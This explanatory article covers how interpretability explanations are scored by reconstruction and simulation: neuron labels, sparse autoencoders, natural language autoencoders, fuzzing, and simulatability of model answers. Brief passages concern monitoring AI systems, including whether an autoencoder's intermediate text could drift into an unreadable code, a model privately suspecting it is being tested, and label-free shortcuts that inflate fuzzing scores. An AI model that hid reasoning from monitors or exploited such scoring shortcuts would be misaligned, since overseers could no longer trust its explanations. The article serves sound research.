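# Reconstruction error as a test of whether an explanation is faithful

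## What does it mean to test an explanation by reconstruction?

A reconstruction test is a way of scoring explanations of what happens inside a neural network. A person, or more often an AI model, writes an explanation of some internal quantity. A second model then guesses the quantity from the explanation alone. The closer the guess is to the actual quantity, the higher the explanation scores. Researchers applied the test to short labels for single neurons in 2023 and to whole passages of English in 2026.

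### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process the text through a stack of layers. Google's Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, and Meta's Llama-3-8B has 32. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that all the layers share. At each token position, the stream holds one vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them, so the vector at layer 20 is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the first 20 layers have added.

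An activation is the vector of numbers that a network holds at one layer and one token position while it processes an input. Each activation in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers.

A neuron is a single unit inside a layer. It produces one number at each token position, and it "fires" on a token when that number is large. Suppose a neuron fired whenever the text reached the word "blue" and stayed near zero otherwise, and changing its value pushed the model's output towards or away from blue things. The label "blue" would then be easy to defend. But many neurons fire for several concepts that seem unrelated, and Barez and colleagues call these neurons polysemantic. One hypothesis is that they result from superposition, in which a network encodes more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons. Whatever the cause, polysemantic neurons are common enough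 that much research has moved from single neurons to whole activations.

### The four parts of the test

The autoencoder, a network that learns to output a copy of its input, is the simplest system structured like a reconstruction test. Its encoder turns the input into an internal code, and its decoder turns the code into an output of the same form as the input. Training adjusts both to shrink the difference between input and output. Copying would be trivial if the code were as large as the input, so the designer restricts the code, traditionally by making it smaller. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, write that this forces the network to find a concise description of the data. Researchers who run reconstruction tests take that phrase more or less literally and treat the code as an explanation.

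Every such test needs a thing to explain, an explanation, a reader that regenerates the thing from the explanation, and a measure of the distance between original and copy. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, writes the arrangement as a game between a speaker and a listener. The speaker sees a target *s* and sends a message *z*. The listener sees only *z* and produces a guess at *s*. The pair's aim is to make the average distance small:

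$$J = \mathbb{E}_{s}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{Speaker}(s)}\big[\,\text{dist}(s,\ \text{Listener}(z))\,\big]$$

The average is over the possible targets and the messages the speaker might send about each one. Three families of methods fill these roles differently.

| | Thing explained | Explanation | Reader | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron label | One neuron's activity on each token of some chosen texts | A short phrase, such as "years between 2000 and 2003" | A simulator: a language model that predicts the activity from the phrase | Correlation |
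| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | A few directions from a learned dictionary, each with a strength | A decoder that adds the directions up | Squared error |
| Text description | An activation | Several short passages of English | A reconstructor: a language model that outputs a vector | Squared error or cosine |

The method for neuron labels comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). One language model writes the label after seeing texts on which the neuron fires, and another uses the label to predict the neuron's activity (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). For text descriptions, the main source is *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic. They train two language models as a pair, called a natural language autoencoder,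 or NLA. The verbalizer turns an activation into English, and the reconstructor turns the English back into an activation.

The simulator in OpenAI's method is a general-purpose model that did not train alongside the model that writes the labels, so it relies mostly on what a label means in ordinary English. An NLA's reconstructor, however, learns together with the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that nothing in the objective requires the text the verbalizer passes to the reconstructor to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. To keep the text in plain English, they rely on how they start the training and on a penalty for drifting away from that start.

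Sparse autoencoders have the same gap between what training rewards and what people want from the result. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation *h* as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, in which nearly all the weights *z* are zero. Training minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation and λ sets the price of using more or stronger directions. The first term rewards a close copy and the second rewards a short recipe. Neither depends on whether a person can make sense of the directions, and Šekrst and Geld point out that the loss would be just as low if nobody could. The names come later, when a person or a model looks at the inputs on which a direction is most active and notes what they have in common. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which applies the method to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes an activation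 as "explained" by its few active directions, and the quotation marks are in the original.

A sparse autoencoder can also reconstruct much of an activation without finding the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from known directions. Each activation was a vector of 100 numbers, formed by adding about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. In the more realistic version, some directions came up far more often than others. All four types of sparse autoencoder they trained captured about 71% of the variation in the vectors, but three found only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the best found 43%. The directions they found were almost all frequent ones, which contribute most to the average error.

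### Measuring the distance

The squared error between an activation $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat h$ is the sum of the squared differences between their entries, $\|h-\hat h\|^2=\sum_i (h_i-\hat h_i)^2$. It is zero for a perfect copy and has no fixed upper limit, so a raw value is hard to interpret by itself.

Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length:

$$\cos(h,\hat h)=\frac{h\cdot\hat h}{\|h\|\,\|\hat h\|}$$

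It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

The usual score for a neuron label is the correlation between the neuron's real activity on each token and the simulator's predictions. Correlation is the cosine of the two series after subtracting each one's mean, so adding a constant to the predictions or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change the score. A simulator that predicted half the real activity on every token would still get a perfect 1.

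The fraction of variance explained (FVE) puts squared error on a scale by comparing it with the error of a very lazy reader, one that ignores the explanation and always answers with the mean activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

If the average error is 0.3 and the lazy reader's error is 1.0, the FVE is 1 − 0.3/1.0 = 0.7. The FVE is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for guessing the mean, and negative for a reader that does worse than guessing the mean. Papers on sparse autoencoders, including the one by Korznikov and colleagues, report the same quantity as "explained variance".

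Cosine and FVE can give very different impressions of the same reconstruction. For two vectors of length 1, the squared error follows directly from the cosine:

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 = 1 + 1 - 2\,h\cdot\hat h = 2\,(1-\cos(h,\hat h))$$

An average cosine of 0.8 therefore means an average error of 0.4. If the lazy reader's error is 0.5, the FVE is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. The FVE is so much lower than the cosine because a lazy reader's error of 0.5 implies that the activations already point in broadly similar directions. A reader that always answered with their mean direction would reach an average cosine of about 0.71 without using the explanation, and 0.8 is a modest improvement on that. If the activations were spread evenly around zero, the lazy reader's error would be 1.0 and the FVE for the same cosine would be 0.6.

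Published scores therefore need their units attached. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale activations to length 1 and report an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 for their Claude models. Chalnev, who arrived at nearly the same method independently in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, scores descriptions by cosine. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, uses a third scale, which starts from a centred cosine and sets its zero at the average score between reconstructions and activations that do not belong together:

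$$\tilde r=\frac{\cos(\hat h,h)-\text{floor}}{1-\text{floor}}$$

An NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, scores 0.84 on this scale. This score alone doesn't show that it is better than an NLA with an FVE of 0.7, because ranking the two would require the average error and the baseline error for both.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

All of these measures compare numbers with numbers. The hope is that an explanation with a good score is also faithful, and authors use "faithful" in at least three ways. Suppose a user writes to a model in English, and an explanation of one activation includes the statement "the user's first language is Russian". The statement could be true of the input text, if the message mentions a childhood in Moscow. It could be true of what the activation encodes, if the vector carries the information "Russian speaker", whether or not that information is correct.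 Or it could be true of what the activation does in the model, if that information leads the model to reply in Russian.

An explanation can be unsupported by the text and still describe the activation accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one such conversation, the NLA's explanations described the user as really a Russian speaker before any plausible cue in the message. The text didn't support this description, but it may well have matched what the activation encoded, since the team later found training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. Conversely, Denamganaï notes that an activation need not encode every detail of its input, so a correct statement about the text can still misdescribe the activation.

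The distinction between what a neuron encodes and what the model uses predates NLAs. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) test the two separately. Suppose a neuron is labelled "years between 2000 and 2003". To test what it encodes, they check whether it fires on strings that fit the label and stays silent on others. To test whether the model uses it, they give the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's value with the value it takes when the prompt contains a different year, and see whether the answer changes to match. The second experiment is an intervention because it changes an internal state and compares the model's output with what the explanation predicts.

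Researchers define the faithfulness of NLAs in different ways. Šekrst and Geld call an explanation faithful when the role it assigns to a state is the role that state plays in producing the output. Dingeto judges each claim by whether it is true of the activation and whether the reconstruction depends on it, and explicitly excludes the model's later computation. In practice, Dingeto's audit checks truth against the source text. Denamganaï distinguishes truths determined by the input conversation, truths determined by the hidden state, and truths about the whole computation, such as what a model plans or intends. People monitoring AI systems are mostly interested in plans and intentions, but Denamganaï's experiments cover only truths determined by the input conversation, because those are the only ones anyone can check by reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' figures for false statements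 have the same limit.

### Why researchers use the test

The test is also appealing in large part because it doesn't require researchers to know what an activation encodes. Supervised training of a model to answer questions about activations requires examples with known answers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that such examples exist only where researchers can learn what an activation encodes. Nobody has the answers for a question like whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested. A reconstruction test instead compares the reconstruction with the original activation, which researchers can record by running the model once.

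Interventions also do not need human labels for every activation, but they are slow. Šekrst and Geld, who consider intervention the better standard, concede that tracing and checking a single chain of internal steps takes a lot of human effort for each prompt, and that the method does not scale to models with millions of internal features.

Reconstruction also gives every explanation a score. Researchers can use these scores to rank explanations, compare methods, track progress during training or, as with NLAs, reward the verbalizer during training. OpenAI released labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, far more than people could have inspected by hand. The team could use the scores to find the method's weaknesses, including poor results on larger models, and to measure improvements. They raised the score by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to a label, then revising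 the label based on how the neuron responded to them.

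## How is a neuron's label scored by simulating the neuron, and what does the score miss?

In 2023, OpenAI labelled the 307,200 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model has 48 layers, each with 6,400 of these neurons. GPT-4 wrote the labels and also simulated the neurons.

### From top texts to a score

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI's team labelled GPT-2's neurons. The team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the model and recorded how strongly every neuron fired on every token. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts where its activation peaked highest. GPT-4 received these as a list, with one token and the neuron's activation on each line, and wrote a short description of what the neuron fires on.

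To score the label, the team gave GPT-4 the label and some new texts, without the neuron's real activity, and had it predict the activity on each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity over all the tokens together. According to Huang and colleagues, the team used five texts on which the neuron fires very strongly and five random ones for each neuron. This mix is called "top-and-random".

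The team included the top texts partly because most neurons fire rarely, so ten random texts might contain almost nothing to predict. Atkinson and Feucht add that a polysemantic neuron may have no short label that covers all its behaviour, and that the team wanted to know how well the method would work if someone solved that problem. But including the top texts narrows what the score measures. When OpenAI says that a label scoring 0.8 or more accounts for most of a neuron's behaviour, it means behaviour on the top texts, "according to GPT-4".

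The team also proposed a more demanding score, which involves an intervention. They replace the neuron's real activity with the simulator's predictions while GPT-2 runs, and measure how much the model's predictions for the next token change:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}\big(m(x,\,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}\big(m(x,\,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output on a text $x$, $s(x)$ is the simulated activity, $\mu$ is the neuron's mean activity, and JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The formula has the same form as the fraction of variance explained, with the change in the model's output in place of squared error. This score takes a lot of compute, and the team mostly used correlation, which they found tracked it reasonably well.

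### Most neurons got a poor label

OpenAI counted more than 1,000 labels with a score of at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, only 0.6% of the neurons. The vast majority scored poorly, and the average score in layer 10 was 0.147. The thousand highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers. OpenAI's team did not find most of the well-explained neurons very interesting.

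Revising labels with counterexamples and using a more capable explainer both raised the scores, although people still wrote better labels than GPT-4. The largest gain came from changing what was being explained. The team took a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction so that its activity better fitted the simulator's predictions, and repeated the two steps. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.718 for the resulting directions, a big improvement on 0.147. But the procedure selects directions that are easy to label, and GPT-2's actual neurons remain as hard to describe as before.

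Lee and colleagues tried simpler prompts, such as the plain text followed by a list of the tokens on which the neuron fires most. When GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, these prompts raised the average score for random neurons from 0.10 to 0.12 and used less than half as many tokens. With GPT-4 they made no significant difference. For neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35, new GPT-4 labels written with OpenAI's own prompt averaged only 0.23. A weaker simulator may explain part of the drop. Lee and colleagues had to simulate with GPT-3.5 because OpenAI's API did not provide the GPT-4 token probabilities that the simulation needs. Chance could also explain some of it, because selecting neurons for high scores includes some whose scores were high by chance.

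OpenAI acknowledged several limits. Some neurons may do things that no short phrase can describe, or respond to concepts that people have no word for. The labels describe only what makes a neuron fire, not its effects downstream. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might be preparing a capital letter or counting sentences. And because a label describes a correlation and not the mechanism behind it, even a high-scoring label could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

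### An audit of the best labels

To test how far high-scoring labels could be trusted, Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 that scored at least 0.8. They read each label as a claim that the neuron fires on every string that fits the label and on no others.

The researchers needed two sets of sentences for each neuron. For one set, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. For the other, the researchers searched a large corpus for strings that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fits the label. The researchers then checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid and removed the rest.

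In this audit, precision is the share of strings fitting the label that make the neuron fire, and recall is the share of strings making the neuron fire that fit the label. The labels had an average precision of 0.64, an average recall of 0.50, and an average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons got an F1 of zero, so the real labels carried some information, but they were often wrong. For example, a neuron labeled "years, specifically four-digit years" fired on 1959 in a sentence about Castro but not on 2003 in another sentence. It also fired in a sentence about revamping a website.

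The simulation score didn't distinguish the better of these labels from the worse, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. But all 300 labels scored between 0.8 and 1, and even a useful score could show little correlation over such a narrow range. The audit therefore doesn't show whether a label that scores 0.8 is better than one that scores 0.2.

The test is also hard in two respects. First, Huang and colleagues counted any activity above zero as firing, whereas GPT-4 had written the labels from the strongest examples. Second, many labels are too vague to read strictly. More than 30% of all OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", and a label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves it unclear whether lasagne counts. The researchers dropped ambiguous sentences, but they see the vagueness as a flaw in using English for explanations and suggest that a programming language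 might work better.

### Why a wrong label can score so high

Huang and colleagues explain the gap between score and accuracy with an example. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about half of what it covers. To notice, the scorer needs a text that contains "2001". If a fraction $p$ of all texts contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

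$$1-(1-p)^5\approx 5p$$

With $p$ = 0.1%, the chance that at least one of the random texts mentions 2001 is 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, none of them does, so they don't reveal the error and the label can get a perfect score. It would take about 3,000 random texts to have a 95% chance of including at least one that mentions 2001. This calculation leaves out the five top texts, which all mention 2000 and so might be more likely than most to mention 2001 too.

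Even when an error does appear in the scored texts, it lowers the score only slightly. Suppose there are ten texts of 64 tokens, and the neuron fires once in each of the five top texts, equally strongly each time. If the simulator's only error is to predict that the neuron also fires at one "2001" in a random text, the correlation is about $\sqrt{5/6}$, or 0.91. The simulator would have to make three such errors before the score fell below 0.8.

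The top-and-random mix has another weakness, which Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured on 400 of OpenAI's neurons. Because half the texts are top texts, a good part of the variation in a neuron's activity is between texts, and a simulator can earn some of its score by recognising which texts are the top ones, without getting any individual token right. Chen splits the correlation accordingly:

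$$r = \eta\hat\eta\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

$r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the texts' average real and predicted activity, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between real and predicted activity within texts. $\eta^2$ is the share of the variation in real activity that lies between texts, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. A predictor that gives every token in a text the same value can score at most $\eta$.

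OpenAI's files list the top texts first. Chen tried a rule that predicts activity on every token of the first five texts and none on the rest. It scored 0.227 without using the label, while GPT-4's simulations for the same neurons scored 0.160. A score of 0.2 is therefore no evidence that a label is good, though these results don't show that GPT-4 used the order of the texts. This objection applies less to high scores. The average $\eta$ was 0.288, and for a neuron near that average, a score of 0.8 has to come mostly from correctly predicting which tokens within a text activate the neuron.

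### Swapping the neurons' values

The audit's other half tested whether the neurons behind a label affect the model's answers as the label suggests. Huang and colleagues chose a few common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, that cover about 80,000 of the labels. For each concept, they found tasks that GPT-2 XL performs perfectly, such as completing "The capital of Canada is". In this example, they gave a chosen group of neurons the values those neurons had on a prompt about another country, and checked whether the model's answer switched to that country's capital.

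The experiment compared three ways of selecting neurons: by how highly GPT-4 had scored a label for the concept, at random, and by directly measuring how closely each neuron's activity follows the concept's tokens. Neurons selected by label did about as well as random ones on most tasks, though those with labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons selected by direct measurement did far better than either group. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activity followed the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer.

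Some neurons matter more than others for these concepts, but the labels were little help in finding them. Anyone who used the labels to decide which part of GPT-2 to edit would have done about as well by choosing at random. Even a perfect label for one neuron might have failed this test, because Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted, and the effective groups contained hundreds of neurons.

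### Detection and fuzzing

By 2024 many researchers had moved from neurons to features, the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, and scoring each label by simulation takes a lot of compute. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proposed scoring methods that need less compute and argued that simulation favours broad labels.

Its example is a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but a simulator that marks every "stop" would still reach a high correlation, because "stop" nearly always follows one of those words in the texts where the feature fires most. A label that mentions only "don't" is too narrow and misses the firing after "won't". OpenAI's team had come across the same problem, and in its contribution notes it credits Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron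 and first noticing that the labels were too broad.

EleutherAI tests how well a label can be used to separate texts on which a feature fires from texts on which it doesn't. In detection, a language model reads the label and a few texts and picks out those that make the feature fire. Each feature is tested on 50 texts that make it fire, spread evenly from its weakest activity to its strongest, and 20 random texts that don't. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones on which the feature fires. The usual score for both is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on correct and incorrect examples, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

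These scores are much cheaper. EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes this as about 150 times cheaper. Part of the saving comes from using Llama 3.1, an open model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the estimate was $8,500, or about 24 times cheaper than earlier methods. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores, so a label that does well on one kind of score may not do well on the other.

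These scoring methods don't solve the problem of broad labels, as EleutherAI acknowledged. Its examples of texts that don't make the feature fire are random, so they are unlikely to include the cases that would expose a broad label, such as "2001" or "stop" without "don't". The researchers also found that the models were very bad at spotting wrongly marked texts in fuzzing. They tried another method that is closer to Huang and colleagues' test of precision. A model writes ten new texts from the label alone, and the researchers count how many make the feature fire. For a significant fraction of labels, the texts did not make the feature fire.

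Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, extended the same approach and added a score for a feature's effect on the output. They intervene on the feature while the model writes, show the text to another model, and measure how much more probability that model assigns to the label than it does after reading text written without the intervention. They designed this score for features like one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. No simple description of the input predicts when that feature fires, so simulation, detection and fuzzing would all score a correct label for it too low.

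### Simulating neurons in image models

In vision research, some simulators use so little compute that they can run on a whole dataset, so the scorer can avoid top-and-random sampling. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) uses SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a phrase matches an image. The paper's explanations are weighted sums of concepts, such as "$w_1$ × dog + $w_2$ × pet". To predict a neuron's activity on an image, the method multiplies each weight by the probability that its concept is present and adds the results.

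A neuron's label should cover its whole range of activity, because most of the neuron's effect comes from images outside the few that activate it most. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, researchers set neurons to zero one at a time and measured how much the classifier's performance changed on each image. The 0.2% of images on which a neuron is most active accounted for about 1.5% of its total effect, and the top half accounted for only 77%. A label drawn from the top 15 images, as in one well-known method, describes images that account for roughly 0.25% of the neuron's effect.

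Oikarinen and Weng also recommend using different models as the explainer and the simulator. If both are GPT-4, a label could score well even if it contains a misunderstanding they share or a code that means nothing to people. OpenAI's team had considered the possibility of such a code and found that human judges preferred the labels with higher scores.

### Two sanity checks

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests whether 18 measures, drawn from earlier work and standard statistics, would detect a badly wrong label. Its example is a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The last column is the number of pictures that both fit the label and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

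| Label | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall alone can't tell "pet" from "animal", and precision alone can't tell "pet" from "dog".

The missing-labels and extra-labels tests generalise this. The first takes the correct labelling of the inputs and deletes half the positives at random, as if the label were too narrow. The second adds random positives until there are twice as many, as if the label were too broad. A sound measure's score should fall in both tests. The researchers ran them on real units in vision and language models and on artificial neurons that match a concept exactly. A measure passed only if its score fell in more than 90% of cases on every test.

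Ordinary correlation easily passed the extra-labels test, but correlation on a top-and-random sample failed it. Doubling the number of inputs the label covered lowered the top-and-random score for only 60% of the real units and 44% of the artificial ones. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that heavy sampling of top inputs makes correlation behave more like recall, and that this is why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for labels with high simulation scores. On units whose true function they knew, ordinary correlation was the best of all the measures at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones, scoring 0.88 (1 is perfect), while the top-and-random version scored 0.66.

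The main problem with simulation scoring is therefore the choice of texts, and correlation itself is a reasonable measure. But balanced accuracy, the usual score for detection and fuzzing, also failed the extra-labels test. Suppose a feature fires on one text in a thousand, and its label picks out those texts and an equal number of others. Half of the texts it picks out are wrong, but the wrong ones are only about 0.1% of the texts where the feature doesn't fire, so balanced accuracy is still 0.9995. This case is typical because most features fire rarely. Intersection over union, F1, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve all passed the test.

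### Good labels for an untrained model

A label can also be accurate without describing anything a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. The copies had learned nothing about language. An open Llama model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing and detection.

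In the larger models, trained and random networks had very similar scores. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's input with fresh random noise, so that the same word never produced the same input twice, and the scores dropped to about chance. In the smallest models, the trained networks scored higher, which fits an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers on one-layer models.

This is probably because a random network still passes on information about which token it has just received. Many of its features fire on only one token or a few, which makes them easy to label correctly, for example as "the word 'the'". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. This spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers handle more abstract concepts, but not in the random ones. The labels for the random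 networks are correct, but a high average score doesn't show that the autoencoder has found something the model learned. The researchers recommend using a random network as a routine baseline.

### Labels and scores in 2026

Researchers in 2026 still use all these scores. Neuronpedia, a public website that collects feature labels, has an option called *oai_token-act-pair* that runs OpenAI's 2023 prompt with newer models. Small classification tests are also common. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini describes a neuron from its top texts, then sorts 20 new texts, ten that activate the neuron and ten that don't. Its accuracy was 0.866 for a network designed to be interpretable and 0.565 for an ordinary dense one. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads a feature's top texts and grades the feature by a rubric. This isn't a reconstruction test, because it doesn't involve predicting the feature's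 activity. The paper does compare GPT-4o's judgements with those of human annotators.

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) clarify how much these numbers depend on chance in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They scored features in two models many times, changing one part of the procedure each time, and report how much of the variation in scores comes from stable differences between features, on a scale where 1 means all of it. For simulation, this was 0.86 and 0.93 for the two models when they reworded the labels and kept the same texts, but about zero when they drew a new random sample of texts from the same corpus. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another no more than chance would predict. Fuzzing was unreliable under every change, even rewording. Average scores over many features were more reliable, but the choices in the procedure still affected them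 more than the design of the sparse autoencoder did, which is what most papers are meant to compare.

Chen found a simpler defect in the fuzzing scores on Neuronpedia. The site cuts its firing examples to 17 tokens around the strongest one, so the feature's peak is on the ninth token in 91% of them. A rule that answers "correct" whenever the ninth token has a mark, without reading the label or the text, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on 500 features, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had done the scoring. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code. If the reconstruction places the marks on silent examples at random, the rule's balanced accuracy falls to 0.880. Another rule only counts the marks, so it doesn't depend on where the reconstruction puts them, and it reached 0.969.

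The models do not seem to have exploited the shortcut, since they rarely followed the ninth-token rule in the few cases (16 for each model) where it gave the wrong answer. Chen argues that a score is evidence for a label only if it beats the best rule that ignores the label and collapses when the scorer is given a shuffled label. Simulation can pass this test. On ordinary text cut at random places, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The labels therefore give a simulator some information, though considerably less than a score of 0.8 on top texts would suggest.

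Other researchers have tried to improve the labels, often by looking for near misses like those Huang and colleagues used. In *SAGE* (2025), one language model proposes labels, another writes texts to test them, and a third uses the feature's measured activity to decide whether to keep, refine or drop each label. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a similar loop with matched pairs of prompts, and reports that it doesn't always converge and that models are worse at inventing tests for abstract features. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) applies the idea to images. The labelling model also receives pictures that resemble the neuron's most activating ones but barely activate it, which makes the labels more specific. The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) keeps separate hypotheses about what makes a feature fire and what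 the feature promotes in the output, and tests the latter by intervention.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, train a language model to label a feature from its direction. They scale the direction to suit the activations at one layer and add it to those activations while the model reads a fixed request for an explanation. They train the later layers to produce the feature's label. The training labels come from Neuronpedia, after another model has removed those that the features' example texts don't support. The trained model can label a new feature without example texts, and with a small adapter it can label features from a different language model.

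Meng and colleagues evaluate their labels with a judge model, which compares each one with Neuronpedia's label for the same feature. The best version, built on a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, agreed with Neuronpedia on 52% of ordinary test features and 56% of a set with stricter quality control. A version with one billion parameters, working on a late layer, agreed on about 5%. Meng and colleagues say that agreement does not establish that a label is correct, since Neuronpedia's labels are also guesses from top texts. The measure could penalise an improvement, because the judge may well record a disagreement when Neuronpedia's label is too broad and the new one is right. The researchers wanted to describe what a direction represents inside the model, not just what its top texts have in common. However, they trained on labels that describe the top texts, and they have no independent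 measure of what the direction represents. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose tools, uses Neuronpedia's descriptions only to cross-check its own feature labels, and uses its own labels only as aids to the reader.

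## Does the test work for explanations of a model's answers?

Language models can also explain their own answers. A model that reads a patient's record and diagnoses heart disease might add that the patient's age was decisive. To test this explanation, researchers give it to a second model or a person, who predicts how the first model will answer. An explanation is simulatable to the extent that it helps with this prediction. Researchers hope that a simulatable explanation is also faithful, meaning that it names the factors that actually led the model to its answer.

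### Measuring the gain

The reader's accuracy says little by itself, because many answers are easy to guess without an explanation. Researchers therefore subtract the accuracy of a reader who doesn't have it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also divide by the room for improvement, and call the result the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

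*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that readers who didn't see the written reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B predicted 68.3% of its answers, and readers who saw it predicted 77.8%, a gain of 9.5 percentage points. The readers without the reasoning were wrong 31.7% of the time, so the NSG is 9.5/31.7, or 0.30, meaning the reasoning removed about three in ten of their errors. The NSG has the same form as the fraction of variance explained, but its baseline is a reader who hasn't seen the reasoning. A negative NSG means the explanations misled their readers.

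### Explanations that give the answer away

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of label leakage from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. A model chose "exhaustion" and explained that people who run too hard are likely to be exhausted. A reader could pick the right option from this explanation without seeing the question, but would learn nothing about why the model preferred it to "passing out" or "death".

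Hase and colleagues estimate that 85% of the human-written explanations for CommonsenseQA leak the answer, as do 97% of those for SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They don't consider a leaking explanation bad, since good reasons often point to their conclusion. But leakage can make it hard to tell whether the rest of the explanation helps.

Their simulator is T5, a small language model that they train to predict answers from the question and the explanation. During training they sometimes hide one of the two, so that the simulator can also work from either alone. If it can predict the answer from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. They measure the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and the leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is the plain average of the two gains:

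$$\text{LAS}=\tfrac12\big(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}}+\text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\big)$$

Suppose a model writes 1,000 explanations with these results:

| | Explanations | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 900 | 70% | 99% | +29 |
| Non-leaking | 100 | 70% | 55% | −15 |

The overall gain is 24.6 points, but the LAS is only 7 because the explanations that didn't give the answer away made the reader worse at predicting it.

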